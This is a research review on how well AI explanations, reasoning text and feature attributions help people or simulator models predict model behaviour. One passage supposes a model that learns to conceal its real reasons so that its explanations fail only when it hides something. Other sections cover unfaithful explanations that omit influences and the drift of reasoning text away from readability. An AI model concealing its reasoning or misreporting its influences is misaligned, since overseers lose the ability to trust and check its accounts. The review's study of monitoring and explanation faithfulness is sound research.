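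Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction, and their comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. They did well when the explanation contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. For instance, when GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would not think many students were guaranteed a lunch.

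In other cases, a convincing detail misled people. One explanation, about the risks of delivering mail, compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. From this reasonable comparison, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

Explanations also tend to list reasons without showing which ones are decisive. When asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose and would probably be damaged. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. The differences in shape and weight no longer apply, but the Oscars' purpose and the risk of damage do, so a reader has to guess whether those two reasons are enough for GPT-4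 to answer no again. People had the most trouble predicting answers to questions like this one, which reverse an assumption.

### Self-explanations and feature attributions

Researchers can also explain a language model's answer with a feature attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* turned such attributions into sentences to compare them with self-explanations. Three fairly small models answered questions about a passage from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

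The table shows the gains in percentage points, as a range across the three models. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
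| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attributions to sentences helped the simulator more than the explanations that models gave after answering. Attributions to single words hardly helped, probably because it is hard to tell how the model used a word without seeing the rest of the sentence. Rewriting an attribution in more fluent language removed most of its value, so attributions did not help by being easy to read.

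The large advantage of reasoning text may arise because the text gives away the model's next answer. According to the reasoning text in one successful example, the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question asked when this office was founded, so the simulator could predict that the model would give no answer, without learning anything about how the model reasons. This is close to label leakage, and it seems more likely when both questions concern the same passage and the explanation discusses that passage at length.

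Other studies did not find this advantage. Chen and colleagues found little difference between explanations written before and after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were more useful than the models' reasoning text. The reasoning text was also more than five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find. The best format probably depends on the task, so none of these studies alone justifies recommending one kind of explanation.

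### Do omissions make self-explanations useless?

A common objection to self-explanations is that they leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user believes a certain answer is correct. If the cue changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted a real influence. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this method, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by another team, applied it to newer systems.

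An explanation can leave out something important even when nobody has planted a cue. Mayne and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether, according to American census data from 1994, a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000 a year. It answered yes and gave her occupation as the main reason. It also discussed her education, age and working hours and the wage gap between men and women, but not her race or marital status. It answered no for an otherwise identical woman who was black and divorced. The researchers changed both characteristics at once and recorded only one answer, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. But the explanation gave readers no reason to expect a different answer, and all five simulators predicted another yes.

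Mayne and colleagues do not dispute that explanations omit influences, but they object that tests with planted cues become less informative as models improve, because newer models are less likely to follow the cue. If a model ignores the cue, there is no influence to report, so the test can't show whether its explanation would have been honest. This is a good reason to use other tests as well, but it is not evidence that newer models would mention a cue that did influence them.

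The findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. An explanation can describe three real influences on a model's answers and leave out a fourth. If a prediction test uses ordinary variation between people, the explanation's score will mostly reflect the three influences it describes. If the test plants a cue that matches the missing influence, the explanation will score badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation could help someone predict its answers about managers and cleaners, yet give no help when only race and marital status change.

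How serious an omission is depends on what the reader needs to know. A model's explanations could give someone a general idea of how it treats job applicants, but an investigator could not rely on them to find out whether it discriminates by race, however high their average score. In the income data, changes in race were not linked to more misleading explanations, but that result is also an average, so it would help the investigator only a little. It would be better to change only the applicant's race, ask the model several times, and compare its answers.

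Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport what they were doing. A model that had learned to conceal its reasons might give explanations that predict its ordinary answers well and fail only when it was concealing something. Their results can't show how well people could predict such a model from its explanations.

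## Do people read a model's reasoning text the way the model uses it?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could identify which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning text a later one depended on. People did only slightly better than guessing. Reasoning text looks like a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "okay, let's see" and "wait, is that right?", and each sentence seems to lead to the next. Readers naturally assume that a step rests on the earlier steps that would support it in a human argument.

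### Text as a store of intermediate results

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain why the resemblance of reasoning text to human thought could mislead readers. A language model writes one token at a time, and the text so far is all it carries forward. They compare this to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and then loses all memory of what they were doing. That person might do several calculations in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand, so an observer could easily misread the board.

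Their other example is a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate the next one, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The stored list would then start 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well, but anyone who took it at face value would be wrong about what the program was computing.

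These examples show only that a model could use its reasoning text differently from how people read it. Language models learn from human writing, so the ordinary meaning of their words is a reasonable first guess, but we need an experiment to find out how accurate that guess is.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

For their experiment, Levy and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school-level maths problems. They split each reasoning text into sentences and chose a target sentence. Then they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. If q is the problem, s₁ to sₙ are the sentences and M gives the model's next sentence, then sentence c influences sentence t when

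M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the deletion could change the result. A language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the ratings in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

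Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, one of which influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They could earn a bonus for a high score.

On average, the 80 participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48%. The margin of error for the average is about two percentage points either way, so they did slightly better than chance on these questions. People who had a technical background, had previous experience of reasoning text, or spent longer on a question did no better than others.

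The average combines very different results for the two models. People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, so people must have been drawn to particular wrong answers. Levy and colleagues treat this as a difference between the models, but everyone answered the same 50 questions, with the two models represented about equally. A different set of questions might have narrowed or widened the gap.

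Pooled answers were slightly more accurate than individual ones, but they were still usually wrong. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and this majority answer was correct 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions, since ten correct answers make 40% and eleven make 44%. Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was also correct 40% of the time.

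### The sprint example

One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options, with their positions in the text, are:

| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A (1st) | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B (2nd) | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C (4th) | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
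| D (5th) | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, although B seems obvious because the target repeats a fact from it. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" and started to plan a calculation instead of listing the facts.

Deleting B made no difference, presumably because the original problem also gives the length of a sprint. If two places in the text supply the same fact, the model can lose either one and still write the same sentence, so the deletion test counts neither as an influence. The model may well have used B when B was there. The test identifies only sentences the model could not do without, so it can miss others that the model used.

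The same thing may have happened in a problem about sheep, where the target calculates Charleston's flock as four times Seattle's 20. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep," but most people chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many. The text repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting one copy changed nothing. The calculation requires both facts, so someone who chose the wrong one had not badly misunderstood it.

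### Does the change affect the answer?

Levy and colleagues measured only the next sentence. They did not let the models finish to see whether the answer changed. In the sprint example, a model that plans first and lists the facts later would probably still calculate 540 metres.

Some of the changes are small. In a problem about a dance class, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead. The method counts this as a change in meaning, although both versions calculate a quarter of 16. The researchers checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them, but a reader who cares about the answer might not consider this a change.

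Other small changes could matter more. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculated $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This check depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see," though most people thought it depended on a sentence about the discount. Without the opening words, the model went straight to stating the total. The total was already correct, so the check was unnecessary. On a harder problem, a stray phrase at the start might determine whether the model notices a mistake, and few readers would suspect it.

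The results therefore show that people misjudge local dependencies, meaning which sentence shaped the one they are looking at. People may still learn something from reasoning text. A reader could fail all of these questions and still correctly see that the model multiplied three numbers. Reasoning text also helped GPT-5 mini predict other models' answers, although some of that gain may have come from text that gave the answers away.

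Levy and colleagues go further and call these models a new kind of language user, with rules very different from those of people. The experiment doesn't support this because it has no human comparison, such as deleting a sentence from a person's thinking aloud and asking readers how the next one would change. Readers might find that just as hard. The sentence "Let me break this down" also affects what a human speaker does next, and participants may have overlooked it because they were looking for the sentence that supplied the information.

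A stronger test would delete a sentence from the reasoning text, let the model finish, and ask people whether the final answer would change. It would also need harder problems, because both models could easily solve these and may have had little need for their reasoning text.

### Looking for errors in six formats

A reader who only wants to check a solution doesn't have to know how the model produced it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied the use of reasoning to check solutions with 50 people recruited from university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

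The six formats were a direct answer, plain step-by-step text, the most common result of five attempts, a plan followed by its solution, a series of smaller questions, and a reusable template applied to the problem. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, and looked for errors. Only some of the six versions contained an error.

| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Ease of understanding (out of 5) |
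|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Most common of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| Plan and solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

Plain steps did best on every measure except overall preference. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller questions but check plain steps more accurately. The evidence for the preference is weak, because plans won by 13 votes to 11 and smaller questions tied with plain steps.

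Participants were also not good judges of which format helped them. More people said errors were easiest to locate with smaller questions than with any other format. They found most of the planted errors there, but they also raised the most false alarms. A reader who finds a real error and imagines others may reject correct solutions.

These percentages come from very few answers. Each format had at most 50, divided between correct and faulty solutions, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. The success rates for plain steps and smaller questions appear to be 21 of 22 answers and 19 of 21, which are practically the same. The gap between plain steps and plans is much larger, but each of those formats had only six faulty solutions, so the errors planted in the plain steps may just have been easier to spot. The researchers acknowledge that results could depend on the type and position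 of the error.

Participants also had to pick the step that led most directly to the answer, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement ranged from 0.11 for templates to 0.37 for the most common of five attempts, with plain steps at 0.30. So even people who read the same short solution don't all understand how it works in the same way.

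The study can't show whether any of those pictures matched GPT-5's process. The participants read steps that GPT-5 had written in response to instructions such as "let's think step by step". GPT-5 can also reason in text that OpenAI doesn't release in full, so the steps may have been a tidied account of a solution it had already found. The study is therefore better evidence about how to present solutions for checking than about how people read raw reasoning text.

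### Is reasoning text becoming harder to read?

People find some raw reasoning text mentally demanding. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of text explaining answers to questions about time, with 25 people for each kind. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow. Summaries of that text, explanations written afterwards and short correct solutions generated by a program all scored above 4.2. People rated the mental demand of the reasoning text at 4.65 out of 5, and that of the other three below 3. Yet three of four smaller models learned the task best from the reasoning text, so the text that is best for training a model need not be easy for people to read.

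Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) report much more favourable results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate whether a person could follow the reasoning text of five models on hard problems the models had solved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, and the others between 97.3% and 99.9%.

The two results are compatible because the scale used by Emmons and colleagues doesn't penalize length or wrong turns, so a text with clear sentences can score well even if the whole is exhausting to read. Users interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the text was long and repetitive, and they struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself. Neither set of ratings measured whether people had understood the text correctly.

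There is a good theoretical reason to expect reasoning text to become less readable. Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the reasoning text looks like. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

drift = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where x is a prompt, z is the reasoning text and y is the answer. P is the probability that human language would produce that text and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. Drift is zero if the two always match. The reward depends only on y, so z can move any distance from human language without lowering it. Training a model to imitate worked solutions does limit the drift, because the model also has to reproduce the reasoning in them.

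Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the answers, so the proof doesn't show that better models must become unreadable. A model that became more certain of correct answers would drift even if its reasoning text stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that if a model reached correct answers after reasoning that would lead people to wrong ones, the meaning of that reasoning would have changed.

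The researchers also trained three small models on school-level maths problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by imitation. Other small models then read part of the reasoning text, without the problem, and guessed the trained model's answer. For two of the three models, the text was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that drift appears when a model has to learn something new, but three small models and one dataset are limited evidence.

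Sullivan and Koller give an example of a kind of drift that readers could easily miss. A model trained by reward wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant figure was the cost of grooming it. Because the words are ordinary English, a reader would get the wrong idea without noticing a problem. They also reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the words "Ear illusions", which readers would recognize as nonsense and not mistake for an explanation.

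Evidence of a trend in the largest models is weak. Sullivan and Koller state that drift is increasing but do not measure it. An online discussion, *The unintelligibility is ours*, cites the testing organisation Apollo, which found that 0.55% of one model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The relative increase is large, but 0.55% is still only about one token in 180, and the foreign words often made sense in context. The share fell slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so the figures don't show a steady rise.

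Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 models whose reasoning text is public. They gave parts of each text to two much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models answered correctly. More accurate models tended to write text that helped the weaker ones less (correlation −0.39). There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2, which was among the most accurate models and wrote the text that helped the most. The study compared models of different designs rather than successive versions of one model, and no people read the text in this study.

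No published experiment appears to have given people reasoning text from successive generations of a model and tested what they understood. Outside researchers would struggle to run one on the best-known systems because, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, the companies behind GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning text. Bhambri and colleagues' participants found summaries much easier to follow, but a summary can leave out or obscure the odd phrases and wrong turns that influenced what the model wrote next.

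## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Many of the results so far come from language models that read explanations in place of people, mainly because of cost and scale. Hase and Bansal's students could study only 16 examples per test, and there were too few students to tell five explanation methods apart. A language model can process thousands of examples. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran about 24,000 experiments with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, for about $7. Researchers can also give the same simulator the same test for every method, whereas each new group of people differs from the last.

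These experiments measure how much an explanation helps the simulator. Drawing conclusions about people takes further evidence, and researchers have collected little of it.

### Student models

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a student model to imitate the model being explained, which they call the teacher. They compare the student to someone who studies a university's past admissions decisions to predict future ones. If the committee also gives useful reasons for its past decisions, the predictions should improve. The student learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the teacher's outputs for new inputs without explanations. They measure the value of the explanations by the simulatability gain, which here is the accuracy of a student trained with explanations minus that of a student trained without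 them.

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the assumption behind this score, that good explanations should make a student better at simulating its teacher than bad explanations or none. It adds that the student can be a simpler model than the teacher or learn from less data. Without some such limit, the student might imitate the teacher so well that explanations could not help.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted the 10% of words with the highest scores. The researchers built these highlights into the student's training either by pushing its attention weights towards the highlighted words or by making it predict which words were highlighted.

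With 1,000 training reviews and the first kind of training, one student matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations. This rose to 93.9% with highlights from the teacher's attention weights and 92.6% with highlights from integrated gradients, but was 91.3% with LIME. Students of different designs ranked the methods in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across designs and kinds of training.

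The test also resists label leakage. Pruthi and colleagues constructed a useless explanation that highlighted the opening words of positive reviews and the words just after them in negative ones. Anyone who saw these highlights while predicting could tell the label from their position. The student sees highlights only during training, and training on these lowered its accuracy to 82.8%.

To check the ranking against people, Pruthi and colleagues had 30 online workers study 40 reviews with highlights, then predict the teacher model's output for 20 new ones. Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME highlights and 75% for randomly highlighted words. None of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people per group, the study could not have detected gains as small as the student model's, so it neither confirms nor refutes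 the ranking.

There is still reason to doubt that the ranking would hold for people, because people don't use highlights to adjust attention weights, as the student model does. Highlights may help a student model only because they are a convenient training signal. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, the reasoning text that worked best for training most of the small models was also the most tiring for people to read.

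Results can also depend on the kind of simulator. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested the same explanations with trained students and with a prompted language model. For feature attributions written in fixed sentence templates, the gains from the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated.

### Agents trained for one task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues stayed closer to the design of a human study in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Their method, SimEvals, trains a small model, called an agent, to predict the correct answer to a participant's question from the information the participant would see. They train a separate agent for each explanation method and compare the agents' accuracy on new cases.

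They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the agent receives a personal record with an explanation and predicts a model's output, as in Hase and Bansal's income test. In the second, it sees the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, with an importance score for each measurement, and predicts whether a greater length would raise the predicted price. In the third, it sees a model's outputs and explanations for many records and judges whether the training data wrongly listed the average age for some people instead of their real ages.

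The human results for the income task come from Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 20 online workers per explanation, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature. The agents' figures are for the largest amount of data the researchers tried.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
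|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Income | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Income | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Furniture | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Furniture | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Furniture | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Furniture | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data fault | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Data fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data fault | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

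In all three tasks, people did best with the explanations that helped the agent most. In the furniture and data fault tasks, the large gaps between methods were statistically significant for people too. This is good evidence that an agent can pick out promising methods, at least in small sets where one method is clearly best.

The match on the income task is less convincing. The agent saw an explanation of each test input, but Hase and Bansal withheld these explanations in their forward test to prevent label leakage. The agent's perfect score with LIME may therefore be due to leakage. The human figures also combine results from the forward and counterfactual tests, so people and agents were not doing the same task.

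On the furniture task, LIME fits a linear formula around each item, so the sign of its weight for length more or less gives the answer. An agent reached 92.9% after four training examples, while many people had not learned to use the weights after 15. SHAP scores are less direct, because a positive score for length means that this item's length contributes to a high price, but a longer item might still be cheaper. In a pilot, many participants thought a positive score meant that the price would rise with length, so the researchers shortened their definition of the scores to discourage this reading.

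In the final study, people with SHAP scores were right only 41.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without explanations, but some of them may have made the same mistake. Testing with an agent is unlikely to reveal this harm, because an agent learns from correct answers and can learn to ignore a misleading score or even reverse it.

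### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no special training and reads instructions, examples and explanations as text, much as a participant would. *ALMANACS* (2023), a fully automated benchmark that uses such a model as the simulator, tested whether four kinds of explanation, including attention weights and integrated gradients, made the behaviour of two language models easier to predict. Averaged over all topics, none of the four did better than no explanation. The paper still calls human evaluations the gold standard, and its negative result is hard to interpret without them, because the explanations may have contained nothing useful or the simulator may have failed to use what they contained.

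*ConSim* applied the idea to concept-based explanations of text classifiers. One classifier read short biographies and predicted the person's occupation. The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task. It may also read a list of concepts, each described by the five words that activate it most, and which concepts matter for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it may see 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output.
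3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without any explanation, to avoid label leakage.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them. In one example, one concept for "dentist" contained the words "dentistry", "tooth" and "teeth", and another contained "Patel", "Bangalore" and "Delhi". A simulator needs information like the second concept, because few readers would guess that Indian names push this classifier towards "dentist".

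The researchers compared five ways of finding concepts in a classifier's activations. They also tried treating each unit as a concept, and giving no explanation. They compared scores only when everything else was the same, and ranked each method by how many others it beat in at least half of these comparisons. The table gives the rankings from all the GPT-4o mini experiments and from a smaller set that they repeated with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5.

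| Concepts from | GPT-4o mini, all | GPT-4o mini, smaller set | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Single units | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

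Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation pattern by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked first every time. The two lowest-ranked methods pack as much information as possible into a few directions. The three simulators mostly agree, but language models could agree with each other and still differ from people. The researchers acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking. They rely on De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that results from language models correlated strongly with human performance.

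When the simulator in *ConSim* saw the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they ran further experiments that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Some methods scored clearly better than no explanation, but only in these further experiments.

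### Solving the task without the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, some of the same researchers (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem by repeating the test with newer simulators and more datasets, and by adding feature attributions and written reasons. They found broadly the same ranking of methods. But with real class names, concept explanations typically raised scores by only one to three points for three of the four simulators, and the other two kinds of explanation helped even less. The fourth, Llama 3.1, did worse with explanations.

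The simulators could do well with almost no information. With only a description of the task and the class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although they had seen none of the classifier's outputs. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that a simulator matches and b is the share of its errors, then in a balanced test

score = ½ · a + ½ · b

A simulator that always gave the true answer would have a = 1 and b = 0, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires a + b = 1.4. Since a can't exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4, so the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched half of the errors.

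The simulator presumably does this by making similar mistakes when it classifies the texts itself. Both systems might classify an ambiguous biography of a surgeon as a physician's. A balanced test can't rule this out, because the simulator and the explained model misclassify the same texts.

On one set of film reviews, by contrast, simulators given only the class names identified the true label more than 90% of the time, so they matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews. Explanations hardly changed this. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer would differ, did not help and generally lowered scores across the datasets.

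Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators' own knowledge of a task mostly determines their predictions, and that explanations change them only a little. They point out that a simulator's predictions were 77 to 90% the same whichever explanation it received, or if it received none. Two very different explanations of "dentist" also led to the same average score, 0.712, for a set of three medical occupations. One linked the class to "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", and the other gave words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it.

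The dentist example also fits another interpretation. Any simulator already has the information that dentists work on teeth, so it could have taken full account of the first explanation and still gained no information about the classifier. The clearest gains came from texts with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge helped less. Poché and colleagues accept that their results do not show that simulators ignore explanations.

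Other experiments show that simulators can use explanations. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's self-explanations with another model's, their simulators' predictions became less accurate, which would not have happened if the simulators had ignored the text. Poché and colleagues also used fairly small simulators, with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning text, and say that larger ones might behave differently.

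### When naming the class is the best explanation

Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the simulator from simply classifying the texts, but the simulator then has to work out what each label stands for. An explanation can help with that without revealing anything else about the classifier.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues invented an "explanation" in which each concept is just the name of a class. For example, it might pair Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". With real class names, it was no better than giving no explanation, as one would expect. With anonymous labels, it beat every real method. The simulator's average score was 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with a sparse autoencoder, the best real method.

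The sparse autoencoder's advantage over no explanation was about 12 points with anonymous labels, but at most about two when the simulator was given the class names. Much of the larger gain probably came from using the explanations to work out which class each label stood for. Some of it could still be genuine, since anonymous labels may also make the simulator rely more on the explanation.

The same problem could affect *ConSim*'s original ranking. In its example of non-negative matrix factorisation, nine of the ten occupations had a concept whose five words included the occupation's name. A method that produces such concepts would do well with anonymous labels whether or not it described the classifier's reasoning. Removing the names from the explanations would not be enough, because "tooth" and "teeth" identify a dentist just as clearly.

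Poché and colleagues recommend including their class-naming explanation in any test with anonymous labels, so that readers can see how much a method gains over a simple leak. They also advise testing on many of the explained model's errors and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from prior knowledge. In their view, researchers should use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each. Researchers should also repeat the test enough times for stable estimates and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

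### Similar scores, different readers

Following this advice would make the scores more informative about simulators, but it would not show that people respond the same way. Direct comparisons give mixed results. SimEvals identified the explanations that helped people most, while the human test of student models was too small to be conclusive. GPT-4 agreed with people about what self-explanations implied slightly more than people agreed with each other, but on only one task. People predicted a unit's activations from its label better than GPT-4 did, whereas Hong and Roth's simulators appeared to gain far more from self-explanations than their volunteers did.

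Most of these comparisons use averages, which can hide large differences. If people and a simulator each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 20 correct answers in common. An explanation could also raise both scores by ten points while correcting entirely different mistakes for people than for the simulator. A better test would give people and simulators the same questions and check whether an explanation changes the same answers in the same direction.

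A language model and a person could give the same answers for different reasons. One reader might expect a longer table to cost more because LIME gave its length a positive weight, and the other because large tables usually cost more. Their predictions would differ as soon as the model being explained did something unusual.

A simulator can overrate an explanation by using information that no person would find. An agent with enough training data could learn to decode Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations, in which the position of the highlighted words reveals the label. An agent can also handle far more detail than a person can. In the pilots for SimEvals, people struggled with the furniture task when the items had three or more features, so the researchers reduced the number of features to two. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* therefore advises giving less weight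 to an agent's accuracy when the explanation is complex.

Testing an explanation on a simulator can also understate how much it helps people, because the simulator may not need it. If Colin and colleagues' heatmaps of leaves helped people partly by teaching them about the two plant families, a simulator that already had that knowledge would have gained less from them. Choosing a more capable simulator, as Poché and colleagues recommend, may make this problem worse. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest simulators gained only about half as many points as the others.

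To bring the simulator closer to human reasoning, Chen, Johnson and colleagues suggest having people define strategies for it to follow. Rawshan and colleagues later did something similar with programs based on students' strategies, but each new task or type of explanation may require new interviews.

### Screening methods before a human study

The best-supported use of a simulator is to decide what to test on people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues designed SimEvals for this purpose and warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy. Suppose a team has ten explanation methods but can test only three. If an agent trained on thousands of examples with correct answers does no better with a method than without it, people who see 15 examples probably won't either. The team can test the methods that give agents a large advantage and ignore small differences between agents,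 which may not carry over to people.

Simulators can also help researchers design the study. In the data fault task, the agent with SHAP explanations was right 63% of the time when it was given a single record and 100% when it was given 1,000. The researchers concluded that participants would need information from many records and showed them plots that summarised 1,000 explanations. A test with one record at a time would probably have failed, and the researchers might have blamed SHAP.

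Screening explanation methods with a simulator can wrongly reject one, because people learn some things from fewer examples than a program needs, and a prompted language model may overlook an explanation. A sensible precaution is to include one rejected method in the human study. If people do well with it, the team knows not to rely on that simulator for similar tasks.

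## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but adding an explanation has made little difference on average. Predicting a model's output and deciding well with its help are separate skills. A doctor who can predict that a program will call a scan healthy still has to judge whether the program is right. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best but were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong.

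### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A person with an AI adviser can make two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the decision has only two options. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, r is the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts, then

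accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

An explanation can increase both r and w and leave accuracy where it was. Here is an invented example with 100 decisions, in which the AI is right 80 times:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |

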